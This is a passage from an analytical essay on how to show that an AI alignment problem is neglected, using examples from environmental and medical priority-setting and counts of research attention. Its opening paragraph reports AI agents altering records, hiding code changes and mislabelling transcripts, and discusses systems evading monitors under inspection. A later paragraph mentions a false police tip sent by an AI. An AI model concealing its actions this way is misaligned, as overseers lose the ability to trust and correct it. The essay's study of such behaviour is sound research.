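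The reply is weakest for deliberate concealment because an AI system, unlike corrosion, may behave differently under inspection. Concealment could still have precursors if systems try it clumsily before they can do it well. Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, which it offers as starting points for measuring similar failures. However, if monitors later catch fewer of these attempts, systems may be concealing less often or concealing better. Developers could test the second explanation by having a separate team regularly plant known examples of concealment in the logs and recording what share the monitors find. This would measure how well monitors detect the kinds of concealment the team can invent, but a more capable system might use others.

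## Using judgements from outside the research field

Incident records leave out failures that nobody has noticed, and the other substitutes for an importance benchmark rely heavily on people who work in or near the field. Another option is to ask people who don't do the research which problems matter. Their grants and reputations don't depend on any particular problem, and some of them would be harmed if the problems went unsolved. But they may have to learn about the technical problems from the same researchers whose priorities they are supposed to check. The best-documented attempts come from environmental regulation and medicine.

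### EPA's ranking of environmental problems

In 1986 and 1987, about 75 senior managers and experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared problems that its programmes normally handled separately. They had no common unit for comparing cancers, damaged rivers and smoggy views. The EPA published the results in *Unfinished Business* (1987). Morgenstern, the director of the agency's policy analysis office, described the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987).

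The staff divided environmental problems into 31 areas, roughly matching existing programmes and laws. Four groups then spent nine months ranking them, one group each for cancer, other health risks, ecological damage and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damage to materials. Nobody tried to combine the four rankings. The groups judged the risk that remained under existing controls and ignored how easily the agency could reduce it. Judging risk this way is close to judging importance as defined here, and it also made the project less threatening to managers whose programmes might rank low.

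These managers were only partly outsiders, since they mostly did not do the research but did run the programmes they were ranking. They also had to guess more than they expected. For example, they had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, which together posed a moderately high health risk, but hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might also have belonged in that category. The 30 could have accounted for a small part of the danger, or for most of it if the agency had studied the worst chemicals first. Morgenstern also observed that established programmes accumulate data that can justify spending more on them, while it is hard to make the case for programmes that address new problems.

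No problem ranked high for all four types of risk or low for all four. The staff then compared the rankings with the agency's effort and with national opinion polls.

| Problem | Estimated risk | EPA effort | Public concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
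| Abandoned hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | Relatively high | Low | High |

Morgenstern concluded that the agency's effort overall matched public opinion more closely than it matched estimated risk. Accidental releases were an exception, since the public worried about chemical plant accidents but the agency did little about them. The usual explanation is that voters' worries shape the laws Congress passes, and GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, noted that those laws left the agency little freedom to set priorities by risk. The agency's work may also affect what the public worries about, because a large programme to clean up waste sites regularly generates news about them.

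The mismatch didn't prove that the agency was wasting its effort. Industrial water pollution posed a fairly low risk partly because the agency had worked hard to control it, and the risk might have risen if that work had stopped. The agency's work on hazardous waste was harder to defend this way, because the risk looked low even without a long history of spending.

### The 1990 review and hidden value judgements

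A new EPA administrator asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the exercise, and 39 scientists, engineers and managers produced *Reducing Risk* (1990). They praised the attempt but found that the 31 problems did not come from any systematic classification. The list mixed pollutants, such as those in drinking water, with sources of pollution, such as oil spills, and exposed groups, such as workers.

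The list also had gaps because it followed laws and programmes. It included damage to aquatic habitats but not habitat loss in general or the decline in genetic diversity. When the board's ecology subcommittee made its own list, habitat destruction and the loss of species were two of the four problems it rated as high risk.

The health subcommittee doubted that anyone could rank health risks accurately with the available data. It named only four areas where the evidence for a high ranking was relatively firm: outdoor air pollution, indoor pollution, drinking water and workers' exposure to chemicals.

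The board also accepted that better data would never produce a purely scientific ranking. Someone has to decide whether a risk to infants is worse than a risk to old people, or whether cancer is worse than infertility. The board wrote that such values "always will — and should" influence the result. Shifrin made a related criticism in the *Yale Law Journal* article *Not by Risk Alone*, arguing that proposals to set environmental budgets by ranking risks translate a political argument into the language of science and can shut out other aims, such as spreading risk more fairly.

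A method for ranking risks can hide a value judgement. Suppose a waste site exposes 100 neighbours to a 1 in 100 chance of fatal cancer, while a common pollutant exposes a million people to a 1 in 100,000 chance. The expected deaths are 1 and 10, so the pollutant ranks first if the aim is to reduce total harm. But each neighbour of the waste site faces a risk 1,000 times as high, so the site ranks first if the aim is to protect the people in most danger. Ranking the two by expected deaths alone means choosing the first aim over the second.

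The EPA kept four separate rankings, which avoids hiding a choice about how to weigh ecosystems against health, because readers can see when a problem is bad for ecosystems but harmless to health. Separate rankings don't help with choices inside a ranking, such as when the group that ranked health risks other than cancer had to compare birth defects with stomach illness.

### What citizens learned in Vermont

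Some critics also considered the EPA's approach undemocratic. Resources' *Comparative Risk and the States* replies that later projects run by states, cities and tribes were different, whatever the early federal work was like. Vermont's was among the most open. Minard writes in *A focus on risk* that a committee of 20 citizens had the final say on which problems to study, how to study them and how to rank them. Minard directed the project, so the account is not neutral.

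State employees drafted the list, and the committee changed it after public forums and a survey. The survey asked people which problems worried them and why, which helped the committee understand what Vermonters valued. The members then spent a year learning about the problems, with training from outside experts and a weekend of briefings by the state's technical staff.

In the survey, people worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The committee ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the state's highest risks and put drinking water in the middle. This suggests that ordinary citizens can absorb technical evidence and change their minds. It is weaker evidence that the committee's ranking was right, because the committee got its information from state staff. For national problems such as indoor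 air pollution, the staff relied heavily on data from earlier projects. If those data were wrong, the EPA and the Vermont committee would have made the same mistake.

Researchers later developed a more standardized procedure, in which experts write a summary sheet about each risk and groups of lay people or officials use the sheets to rank the risks. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested it with 218 risk managers, who ranked the dangers to students at a fictitious school. The managers ranked the risks both by judging each one as a whole and through a calculation based on its separate features, and the two rankings were reasonably consistent. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared the procedure with a nationally representative US survey about threats such as terrorism and natural disasters. The people who had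 deliberated gave better-informed rankings, with less evidence of bias.

These are good reasons to prefer a panel that has studied the subject rather than a quick poll. But consistency shows only that people have stable opinions. Whoever writes the sheets also decides what the panel knows, and for a panel on alignment, that would probably be alignment researchers.

### How patients and clinicians set research priorities

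The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative founded in 2003, limits this dependence by asking outsiders for questions before showing them a list. It organizes partnerships of patients, carers and clinicians. Each partnership follows a six-step process to choose research priorities for one condition or area of health.

1. A steering group that represents patients, carers and clinicians equally agrees on a plan.
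2. The partnership surveys all three groups with an open question about what they want research to answer. It also searches the literature for gaps.
3. An information specialist usually combines similar questions, with help from the steering group. The partnership checks them against systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question, and removes those that up-to-date research has answered.
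4. Patients, carers and clinicians vote, usually online, to cut the list to about 30 questions or fewer.
5. A workshop ranks the remaining questions. Members discuss them in small groups over up to three rounds, and the organizers change the membership of the groups at least once and combine their rankings. The whole workshop then agrees on a top ten.
6. The partnership publishes its priorities, takes them to funders and tracks what happens.

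Cochrane's *James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships* reports that about 30 people attend the workshop, so the final order depends on a small group. But the earlier survey and vote limit what that group can choose from, and neutral facilitators try to keep doctors from dominating the discussion.

Technical knowledge is used mainly at the third step, to establish whether a question is still open, not to decide how important it is. This lets outsiders add subjects that researchers had overlooked. The asthma partnership, for example, gave high priority to breathing exercises. A leading respiratory researcher said that the subject would never have emerged without the partnership, and a funder then paid for a randomized trial.

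### Comparing their priorities with actual trials

The alliance grew partly out of a study of osteoarthritis of the knee. *Relation between agendas of the research community* (Tallon and colleagues, 2000) found that 550 studies of treatments (59%) were about drugs and 238 (26%) were about surgery. Tallon and colleagues also held focus groups and surveyed people who use the research. According to Testing Treatments' *Questions that are important for patients*, separate groups of patients, rheumatologists, physiotherapists and general practitioners all said they did not want more company-sponsored trials comparing another anti-inflammatory drug with a placebo. Patients wanted rigorous studies of physiotherapy, surgery and ways to cope with the disease.

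Surgery was on their list even though it already accounted for a quarter of the studies. A count of papers can make a subject look well covered when its main questions are still unanswered. A total can also hide recent changes. *Epidemiology of research into interventions* examined knee osteoarthritis studies from 1950 to 1998 and found almost the same shares for drugs and surgery, but also a recent rise in trials of physical therapy, education and complementary treatments. It concluded that research did "shadow changes in consumer demands", though with significant gaps.

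*Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. It compared the treatments mentioned in 149 priorities from the alliance's first 14 partnerships with those in random samples of trials that recruited patients in the UK.

| Source | Treatments mentioned | Drugs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
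| Partnerships' priorities | 126 | 23 | 18% |
| Non-commercial trials | 1,069 | 397 | 37% |
| Commercial trials | 798 | 689 | 86% |

The 86% is unsurprising because drug companies test the drugs they sell. The non-commercial trials are more informative, because drugs' share of them was still twice drugs' share of the priorities. If the treatments are independent observations, this 19-point gap is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

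The design of the comparison could explain part of the difference, though. The priorities came from 14 partnerships on subjects such as tinnitus, eczema and pressure ulcers, while the trials could be about any condition. If drugs are more useful for the diseases that are most common in the trial registers, the shares would differ even if researchers and patients agreed about every disease. The registers also consist mostly of clinical trials and may miss non-drug research that uses other methods. One of the researchers who made the comparison, Iain Chalmers, had also helped to found the alliance.

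An earlier study that Crowe and colleagues describe suggests that who chooses the research questions affects which treatments and diseases are studied. When British funders mainly waited for researchers to propose trials, the trials concentrated on drugs and on cancer and heart disease. The trials covered many more kinds of treatment and a wider range of diseases when health departments chose the questions and then invited proposals.

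None of this shows that drug research gets more attention than its importance warrants. Patients who ask for a trial of breathing exercises are saying what they want to know, which depends on both how much they suffer and what they think might help. Their requests are therefore evidence of a mismatch in preferences, but only indirect evidence about harm.

### Who chooses the list in rankings of AI risk

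Public polls on AI are cheap and can reach people with no connection to the field. But the pollsters choose the questions, and sometimes the field has written them. The polls of US voters and Harvard undergraduates mentioned earlier asked whether people agreed with a 2023 Center for AI Safety statement about extinction, which many prominent AI researchers had signed. Agreement shows that the public accepts the researchers' claim. It doesn't show whether people would have named extinction without prompting, or which alignment problem matters most.

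Few people have seen an AI system deceive a tester, so the public relies on news reports, which often cover what researchers and companies announce. This can bias the public's ratings too. In the earlier example, the field's ratings rose by 0.6 for each unit of attention, and the bias estimated from an independent measure was 0.4. Suppose the public's ratings rise by 0.5, but only because heavily studied problems get more press coverage. Using these ratings in place of the independent measure gives an estimated bias of 0.1, only a quarter of the real one. Pollsters could check for an effect of press coverage by comparing the ratings of people who follow AI news closely with those of people who don't, though the second group may be guessing.

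International institutions tend to use categories too broad for comparing alignment problems. For its *Global Risks Report 2024*, the World Economic Forum asked about 1,490 people from business, government, universities and other organizations to rate 34 risks it had chosen. They ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 29th over two years and sixth over ten. The respondents had less of a stake in AI research than alignment researchers do, but the list had only one general entry for AI, along with separate ones for misinformation and cyber insecurity. The ranking can support a claim that AI is important compared with other global problems over ten years, but it can't help anyone choose between working on flawed reward signals and working on deception during tests.

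Governments sometimes don't score a risk. The UK's *National Risk Register* (2023) scores sudden emergencies for likelihood and impact, using assessments that government departments prepare with expert advice. It classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that it doesn't score, so AI's absence from the scored risks doesn't mean the government considered it minor.

Insurers have a stronger reason to be accurate, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. When they choose what to cover, they can learn from claims as well as from experts. But their losses include only the harm that a policy covers. If an insurer expects $50 million in claims from faulty customer-service chatbots, that estimate doesn't measure the risk of a catastrophe that would bankrupt every insurer. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US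 regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. Such an exclusion is ambiguous, because it can mean that an insurer expects large losses or only that it has too little data to set a price.

Citizen panels can give participants more control over the list. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on statements and could add their own, although the organizers supplied some to start with and removed others. Participants did not study the subject for a year, as the Vermont committee had, but this mattered less than it would for a technical question, because people can say how they want a chatbot to treat them without knowing how engineers train it. Their votes didn't measure how often chatbots fail or how much harm the failures do.

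### What outsiders can decide

Outsiders can judge how bad a harm would be much better than they can judge how often it will happen. The false homicide tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police is an example. Detectives know how many hours a false lead can waste, and people who have been wrongly arrested know how it affects a person's life. Neither group can say how often AI agents will submit false tips next year.

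Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers expect one failure mode to cause 20 deaths and 1,000 wrongful arrests a year, and another to cause 5 deaths and 10,000 wrongful arrests. If a death counts as much as w wrongful arrests, the totals are 20w + 1,000 and 5w + 10,000, so the first failure mode is more important if w is above 600. Researchers can't determine w from technical expertise. Choosing it is the same kind of judgement as setting a disability weight, and the public has at least as good a claim to make it as researchers do.

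A panel doesn't need to agree on an exact figure. If its members' answers run from 1,000 to 10,000, they all imply the same ranking of the failure modes. If the answers run from 100 to 2,000, the members disagree about the ranking because their values differ, and more research on the failures may not resolve that. The panel also can't correct the estimates of 20 deaths or 10,000 arrests. If the second failure mode would cause 25 deaths, it is more important than the estimate implies, whatever weight the panel chooses.

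Outsiders can also point out harms that are missing from a list, much as the asthma patients pointed out that breathing exercises were missing. They are most likely to notice harms they have encountered in their own work or lives, and are unlikely to think of a system that behaves well only during tests, because its users can't see that failure.

A panel that ranks whole problems needs someone to supply probabilities, and the organizers can at least measure how much the ranking depends on who that is. They could recruit two groups of researchers who disagree with each other, have each group summarize the same problems, and randomly assign half the panel to read each summary. If the two halves produce similar rankings, the panel's conclusion doesn't depend on which group informed it, but if the rankings differ as much as the two groups' views do, the panelists have mostly repeated what they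 read.

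## Building and checking a claim that a problem is neglected

None of these substitutes does for alignment what DALYs do for medicine, but a claim of neglect doesn't always need a full measure of importance. It is often enough to know whether one problem is more important than another by a large enough factor, and counting attention shows how large that factor must be. For example, if one problem gets ten times as much attention as another, the second is neglected relative to the first unless the first is at least ten times as important. A proxy, an imperfect measure used because the right one doesn't exist, may be good enough to show whether it is.

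The steps are to name the problem and the harm, count the attention the problem gets, match research to harms, choose at least two proxies for importance, compute the threshold, test that threshold, and only then word the claim. The main example below is multi-agent safety, which deals with harm from interactions between AI systems.

### Naming the problem and the harm

"Multi-agent safety is neglected" is too vague to check. The definition that Saeri and colleagues gave their panel covers conflict and collusion between AI systems, failures that spread from one system to the next, and new security weaknesses. Researchers could be working hard on the security weaknesses while ignoring collusion. The claim also needs a comparison, a period and a kind of attention. A version that someone could check is:

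> From 2019 to 2026, conferences published fewer papers on harm from interacting AI systems than on deceptive AI systems, relative to the harm expected from each by 2030.

This compares one harm with another. Many claims of neglect instead compare a harm with a popular research method, such as interpretability, because the published counts list methods.

### Counting attention

The largest count so far, published in 2026, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers by their titles and abstracts. Three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted the papers since 2019. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers and assigned each of these to one of 17 topics.

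| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Control (limiting the damage an untrusted system can do) | 9 | 0.4% |

The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears, and anything companies don't publish. For example, it includes nine papers on control from eight years of conferences, but a review of the field lists 22 papers and posts on control from a single year.

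The category boundaries are also uncertain. The model had separate classes for explainable AI, truthfulness and fairness, so the interpretability total depends on which papers it put in those classes instead. A topic can even stop being counted as safety research because it succeeded. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began that way and is now an ordinary way to build a chatbot.

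The count gives a paper that took a weekend the same weight as one that took two years, and a narrow paper the same weight as one about a likely route to catastrophe. The people who made the count wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but they left this out because they found that language models judged it poorly and even human judgements sometimes contradicted each other. They did score how central safety was to each paper, but a paper can be entirely about safety and still concern a minor danger.

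Working time is closer to what "attention" usually means. The 2025 shallow review of technical AI safety, a yearly list of research agendas, estimates the number of full-time workers on many of them. Its *Methodology* page explains that the same person or paper can appear under several agendas, and that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems people can already write papers about. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

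Small agendas are especially hard to estimate. A researcher whose agenda was listed at 1 to 10 workers in the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, commented that the true average for the year was 2. An analyst who used the middle of the range would have overestimated the number of workers by a factor of almost three.

The 2025 ranges for the 14 interpretability agendas add up to between 384 and 934 full-time workers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that all technical AI safety work has only about 600, so the upper figure can't be right if that estimate is. Double counting probably explains part of the excess. Differences over who counts as a safety researcher could explain more, because the shallow review counts over 500 people as working, in "some sense", on routine model training at AI companies.

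The number of people working on multi-agent problems depends on which agendas are counted. Two agendas, with 20 to 25 workers between them, are strictly about several AI systems interacting. The review's multi-agent section includes four more, on subjects such as whose values a system should follow, and counting those brings the total to 40 to 65 workers.

| Measure of attention | Interpretability | Multi-agent safety | Ratio |
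| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference papers, 2019–2026 | 657 | 45 | 14.6 |
| Papers and posts in the 2025 review, two agendas | 202 | 24 | 8.4 |
| Papers and posts in the 2025 review, six agendas | 202 | 62 | 3.3 |
| Full-time workers, two agendas | 384–934 | 20–25 | 15–47 |
| Full-time workers, six agendas | 384–934 | 40–65 | 6–23 |

Interpretability is ahead on every measure, but the ratio ranges from about 3 to 47, so publishing only the 14.6 leaves out how widely it varies.

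An older count shows how quickly these figures go out of date. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen were on mechanistic interpretability. None was on multi-agent safety, although DeepMind had published on interactions between AI agents more generally. None was on control, yet the 2025 review lists all three companies among those working on it. The first version of the count also wrongly excluded some papers because of a fault in the code, which Delaney and colleagues then corrected.

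### Matching research to harms

The next step is a crosswalk, which matches research agendas to alignment problems. The shallow review provides one, with a guess for each agenda about which entries on a list of problems it would help with if it succeeded. This example also shows where the matching is difficult.

Some research doesn't match any problem. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists more than 100 full-time workers on evaluations, which test what AI systems can do. For the alignment problems that evaluations could help with, it lists "none; a barometer for risk". An analyst could leave those workers out, divide them among all the problems the tests measure, or count them in a separate row. Leaving them out would make problems that depend on testing look more neglected than they are.

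Other matches are disputed. The researcher who corrected the staffing estimate also rejected one of the problems listed for the agenda. The work was meant to help people understand most of the problems, not to solve them. Whoever builds a crosswalk should ask the researchers what their work is for, but shouldn't let them decide alone, since they may say it addresses too many harms or too few.

Interpretability is the hardest case because it is a method used on many problems. One solution is to divide its papers among the harms they help address. The following table uses real paper counts and invented percentages.

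| Research topic | Papers | Share for deception | Share for multi-agent harm | Credit to deception | Credit to multi-agent harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 100% | 0% | 34 | 0 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 45 |
| Interpretability | 657 | 20% | 2% | 131 | 13 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 50% | 10% | 27 | 5 |
| Total | | | | 192 | 63 |

Before the crosswalk, deception had fewer papers than multi-agent safety (34 against 45), and afterwards it had three times as many. This result depends mostly on the share of interpretability that counts as work on deception, which is set at 20%. At 5% the ratio would be 1.5, and at 40% it would be 5.1.

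Two people should fill in the percentages separately, before either sees the totals, and publish both versions. Reading a random sample of 100 interpretability papers would give a better estimate than guessing. If 20 of them tested a way to detect deception, the 95% range for the true share would be roughly 13% to 29%, much narrower than 5% to 40%.

The measures of importance should use the same list of harms. The project behind the Delphi study comes close to this. According to MIT Sloan, the project combines the risk catalogue on which the study's list is based with a tracker that links risks to over 1,400 incidents. Someone who sorted research papers into the same 24 types of risk could compare attention, expert ratings and incidents without having to match different sets of categories each time.

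### Choosing proxies

At least two proxies for importance are necessary, and their biases should differ. Two surveys of the same community probably share most of their biases, so they add little more than one survey would. A better pair is a survey of specialists, who may overrate a problem that many people already work on, and a record of incidents, which leaves out failures that nobody detects. If both proxies put the importance ratio on the same side of the threshold, a single bias is unlikely to explain the agreement.

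An analyst should choose proxies before calculating their results. An analyst who tries six proxies and reports only the two that show neglect has not tested the claim. A useful check is to ask whether the analyst would still accept a proxy if it showed that the problem was not neglected.

Two proxies for importance are available for multi-agent safety, though both are expert surveys. The first is O'Brien and colleagues' importance scores, which run from 1 to 5. Five areas on the safety of interacting agents average about 4.5, with six or seven raters each. A sixth, on mechanism design and communication between agents, scored only 2.8, and including it lowers the average to 4.2. Four areas of interpretability average 3.7, with seven or eight raters each.

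The other is the Delphi study's set of probabilities. The panel considered one scenario in which companies and governments carry on as they were, and another in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In the second scenario, the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 5% for every risk and about 12% for the highest, so no risk was more than about 2.4 times as likely as another to cause a catastrophe.

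A third proxy of a different kind, such as incidents sorted by cause or a threat model, would add more than another survey.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose attention should be proportional to importance. If A is the attention a problem gets and I is its importance, multi-agent safety is neglected relative to interpretability when

A(multi-agent) / I(multi-agent) < A(interpretability) / I(interpretability)

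Rearranging gives

I(interpretability) / I(multi-agent) < A(interpretability) / A(multi-agent) = 657 / 45 = 14.6

So multi-agent safety is neglected unless interpretability matters more than 14.6 times as much, which is the break-even ratio. To check this claim, a reader only has to judge whether the ratio of their importance is above or below 14.6, not how important either one is. People who disagree about the total risk from AI by a factor of a hundred can still agree on that judgment.

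The threshold depends on the assumed rule relating attention to importance, as well as on the count. In the NIH figures for 2006, each doubling of disease burden was associated with only 37% more funding. If alignment researchers followed that pattern, a topic would have to be about 370 times as important as another to get 14.6 times the attention. If attention should instead rise with the square of importance, a ratio of 3.8 would be enough. A proportional rule lies between these two and is easy to explain, but it is still an assumption, and anyone claiming that a problem is neglected should state it.

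Both proxies appear to support the claim that multi-agent safety is neglected, whichever way attention is counted. The scores that O'Brien and colleagues collected are higher for multi-agent safety than for interpretability, so the importance ratio would be below 1. The Delphi figures allow a ratio of at most about 2.4, which is still below the lowest attention ratio, 3.3.

### Testing the result

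That conclusion is weaker than it looks because five-point ratings don't yield meaningful ratios. A 4 on an agreement scale doesn't mean twice as much importance as a 2. Averages can only range from 1 to 5, so one topic's average can be at most five times another's. A topic with a fifteenth as many papers as another would therefore count as neglected however the raters scored the two. Renumbering the scale from 0 to 4 would also change the ratios, even if the raters' opinions stayed the same.

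The ratings rank the two topics, and a ranking would be enough here. If multi-agent safety really is at least as important as interpretability, the ratio is at most 1 and the claim holds. But different people rated the two topics, and they chose subjects they knew. Seven specialists in multi-agent safety may have rated their own field generously while eight specialists in interpretability rated theirs harshly. The checks for circularity described earlier would help, but the survey was anonymous and asked respondents only about broad fields of expertise, such as machine learning or public policy.

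Probabilities can be compared as ratios, but the limit of 2.4 applies only to the chance of crossing the Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe. Two risks with the same chance of crossing it could differ a thousandfold in expected deaths.

Errors in the attention count matter less. If the language model missed half of the multi-agent papers, the true number would be 90 and the ratio would fall to 7.3. If a third of the interpretability papers were also unrelated to serious harm, the ratio would fall to 4.9, which is still a substantial gap.

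The most damaging test is to check what the claim compares. Interpretability harms nobody, so it has no importance in the sense used here. The Delphi study's closest entry is lack of transparency, which covers problems such as being unable to find and correct a system's errors. But researchers also use interpretability to look for deception, hidden abilities and flawed goals. Its importance would have to be some part of the harm from all these problems, and it might not be absurd to put that part at 14.6 times the harm from multi-agent failures.

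Comparing multi-agent harm with deception avoids this difficulty, but the result is much less clear, mainly because the comparison is now between two harms. With the invented crosswalk, the break-even ratio is 3.0, and it could be anywhere from 1.5 to 5.1. Many researchers could reasonably think that deception accounts for three times as much expected harm as multi-agent failures, since a deceptive system could defeat the tests meant to catch other problems. The Delphi study has no separate entry for deception, which falls under both misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

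### Neglect and the value of the next researcher

Which problem the next researcher should work on depends on the marginal return, which is how much harm one more researcher would prevent. Even a sound claim of neglect doesn't establish how large that return is.

Proportional attention is the best allocation under one simple assumption. Suppose each doubling of the number of people working on a problem removes the same share, t, of its harm, and t is the same for every problem. With n people at work, one more prevents about

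1.44 × t × I / n

This is equal across problems when n is proportional to I, so moving someone from one problem to another would gain nothing. If t differs between problems, the best allocation is no longer proportional to I.

For example, take two problems that would each cause 1,000 deaths. 292 researchers work on one and 20 on the other, the same 14.6 to 1 ratio as above.

| | Crowded problem | Neglected problem, equally tractable | Neglected problem, much harder |
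| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | 292 | 20 | 20 |
| Harm removed by each doubling | 5% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Deaths prevented by one more researcher | 0.25 | 3.6 | 0.22 |

If the problems are equally tractable, the next researcher prevents almost 15 times as many deaths by joining the smaller field. If the neglected problem is much harder, the researcher does slightly more good in the crowded field. That problem is equally neglected in both cases, because neglect doesn't depend on tractability.

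Returns can rise as a field grows, because some problems need a minimum team, a shared test environment or access to a company's models before anyone gets results. The third researcher on such a problem may achieve nothing, while the thirtieth achieves a lot. O'Brien and colleagues found eight areas that respondents rated highly important but doubted that $10 million over two years would advance much. All eight were either security engineering, such as protecting the keys to a model's weights, or attempts to understand a model's reasoning in depth. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. A large grant can therefore be worthwhile in an area where a small one would not be.

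Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* reports a similar pattern in AI security, where many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. Such problems may be neglected partly because they are difficult. If researchers have tried a problem and left because they made no progress, a low paper count is partly evidence of low tractability.

The return also depends on who the next researcher is and what others will do. Delaney and colleagues point out that academics can do useful interpretability work without the largest models, so a university researcher might contribute more to interpretability than to a neglected problem that requires access to those models.

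Delaney and colleagues also looked at whether companies would gain from each kind of research through a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or more useful products. They didn't expect companies to become much more motivated to work on multi-agent safety, so that gap may last unless someone else funds the work. A gap that companies have a commercial reason to close may disappear before a new grant produces anything. But they warn that their counts alone can't identify good funding opportunities, because they didn't assess how promising each approach was or whether it might do harm.

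### A second case: power concentration

Counts of research attention exist for multi-agent safety, but the importance ratio is in doubt. Experts rate the harm from AI concentrating power in a few hands as high, but measures of how much research addresses it are mostly missing.

Naming the harm is already difficult. The Delphi study's category combines concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits, so someone who fears a coup and someone who fears monopoly profits could both rate it highly. The category also isn't an alignment problem as defined here, since a system that does exactly what its owner intends could help that owner seize power. Still, the field's surveys include it, and people do call it a neglected alignment problem.

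The panel put the probability of catastrophe from power centralization at 18%, about the same as for misalignment. There are no research ratings for it because O'Brien and colleagues dropped the area when too few people rated it. Paper counts can't replace those ratings. Power centralization isn't one of the 17 topics in the conference count, and the closest topic, policy and governance, has 26 papers. Economists, lawyers and political scientists seldom publish at machine-learning conferences, and the shallow review leaves out policy, so a count of zero in either source would show only that the source doesn't cover the relevant work.

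The break-even method still works if the unknown is attention instead of importance. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 500 people work full time on non-technical AI safety, alongside the 600 on technical work. Suppose half of the technical workers, 300 people, deal mainly with misalignment. Using the Delphi probabilities, equal treatment would require

300 × 18 / 17 ≈ 318 people

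on power concentration. That would be nearly two-thirds of all the non-technical workers, leaving fewer than 200 for every other policy question about AI safety. The panel's interval for power centralization, 12.1% to 24.8%, gives a range of about 214 to 438.

It would be surprising if so many of them worked on this one subject, so the figures suggest that the AI safety field neglects it. They don't show that the world as a whole does, because competition authorities, labour economists and scholars of democracy may do relevant work without thinking of it as AI safety. Counting that work would require a search of law, economics and political science journals and a rule for which papers to include. The rule should probably include a paper on who controls the computing power for AI but exclude a general paper on monopoly.

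Even if the gap is real, more technical research may not be the right response. With practical mitigations, the panel's estimated probability of catastrophe fell by about 39% for power centralization, to 11%, and by about 58% for competitive dynamics, from 16.6% to 7%. One expert called the forces behind power centralization "difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone". Saeri and colleagues conclude that such dynamics should be addressed through competition policy, labour protections and governance, not by developers' safety teams.

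The comparison between 39% and 58% is only suggestive, because each panelist could imagine a different set of mitigations. The panelists also weren't asked how tractable any risk was. If, to use invented numbers, policy could lower the risk from power concentration by 5 percentage points and technical methods could lower it by 0.2, technical work would account for about 4% of the possible reduction. Even if no engineers worked on power concentration, their absence would then be a small part of the problem.

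The evidence supports this wording:

> Experts rate the harm from AI-driven power concentration about as highly as the harm from misalignment. AI safety organizations probably give it less attention than that rating justifies. Nobody has counted the relevant work in law, economics and political science, and technical research may do little to address power concentration.

### Wording the claim

An unqualified claim that a problem is neglected should hold under every defensible proxy for importance and every reasonable count of attention. Some proxies have to be ruled out as indefensible, or one bad proxy could defeat any claim. A proxy isn't defensible if it doesn't cover the harm in question. For example, a count of past incidents can't measure the importance of a failure that no current system is capable of. But a proxy shouldn't be ruled out just because it gives an unwelcome answer.

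If the proxies disagree, the claim should be a range. For multi-agent harm, a fair version is:

Three leading machine-learning conferences publish between 1.5 and 5 times as much research on deception as on harm from interacting AI systems, depending on how much interpretability work is counted as deception research. Harm from interacting systems is neglected by comparison if deception is less than 1.5 times as important, and not neglected if deception is more than 5 times as important, but there isn't enough evidence yet to tell whether either is true.

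This claim is less quotable than "interpretability gets 15 times as many papers", but a critic can see which number to dispute. The 1.5 and the 5 come from guesses about interpretability, so anyone publishing the claim would need to say so or replace them with figures from a sample of papers.

Averaging the proxies for importance would hide the difference between them. If one gives an importance ratio of 1 and another gives 9, their average of 5 may be a value that neither supports. Reporting both ratios lets readers draw their own conclusions based on whether they trust incident data or surveys more.

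When a survey has no ratings for an area, a report should say that the ratings are missing rather than call the area neglected. The gap is in the survey, so it is a good reason to collect ratings but isn't evidence that researchers have neglected the area.

Anyone making the claim should also state what evidence would reverse it. For multi-agent harm, one such finding would be that far fewer than 20% of interpretability papers help with deception. If the true share is only 5%, deception gets 1.5 times as much research as multi-agent harm. In that case, if deception is twice as important, multi-agent harm is not neglected by comparison.

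A threat model or a set of incident reports showing that deception causes more than five times as much harm would also reverse the claim, even with the highest estimate of the attention deception gets.

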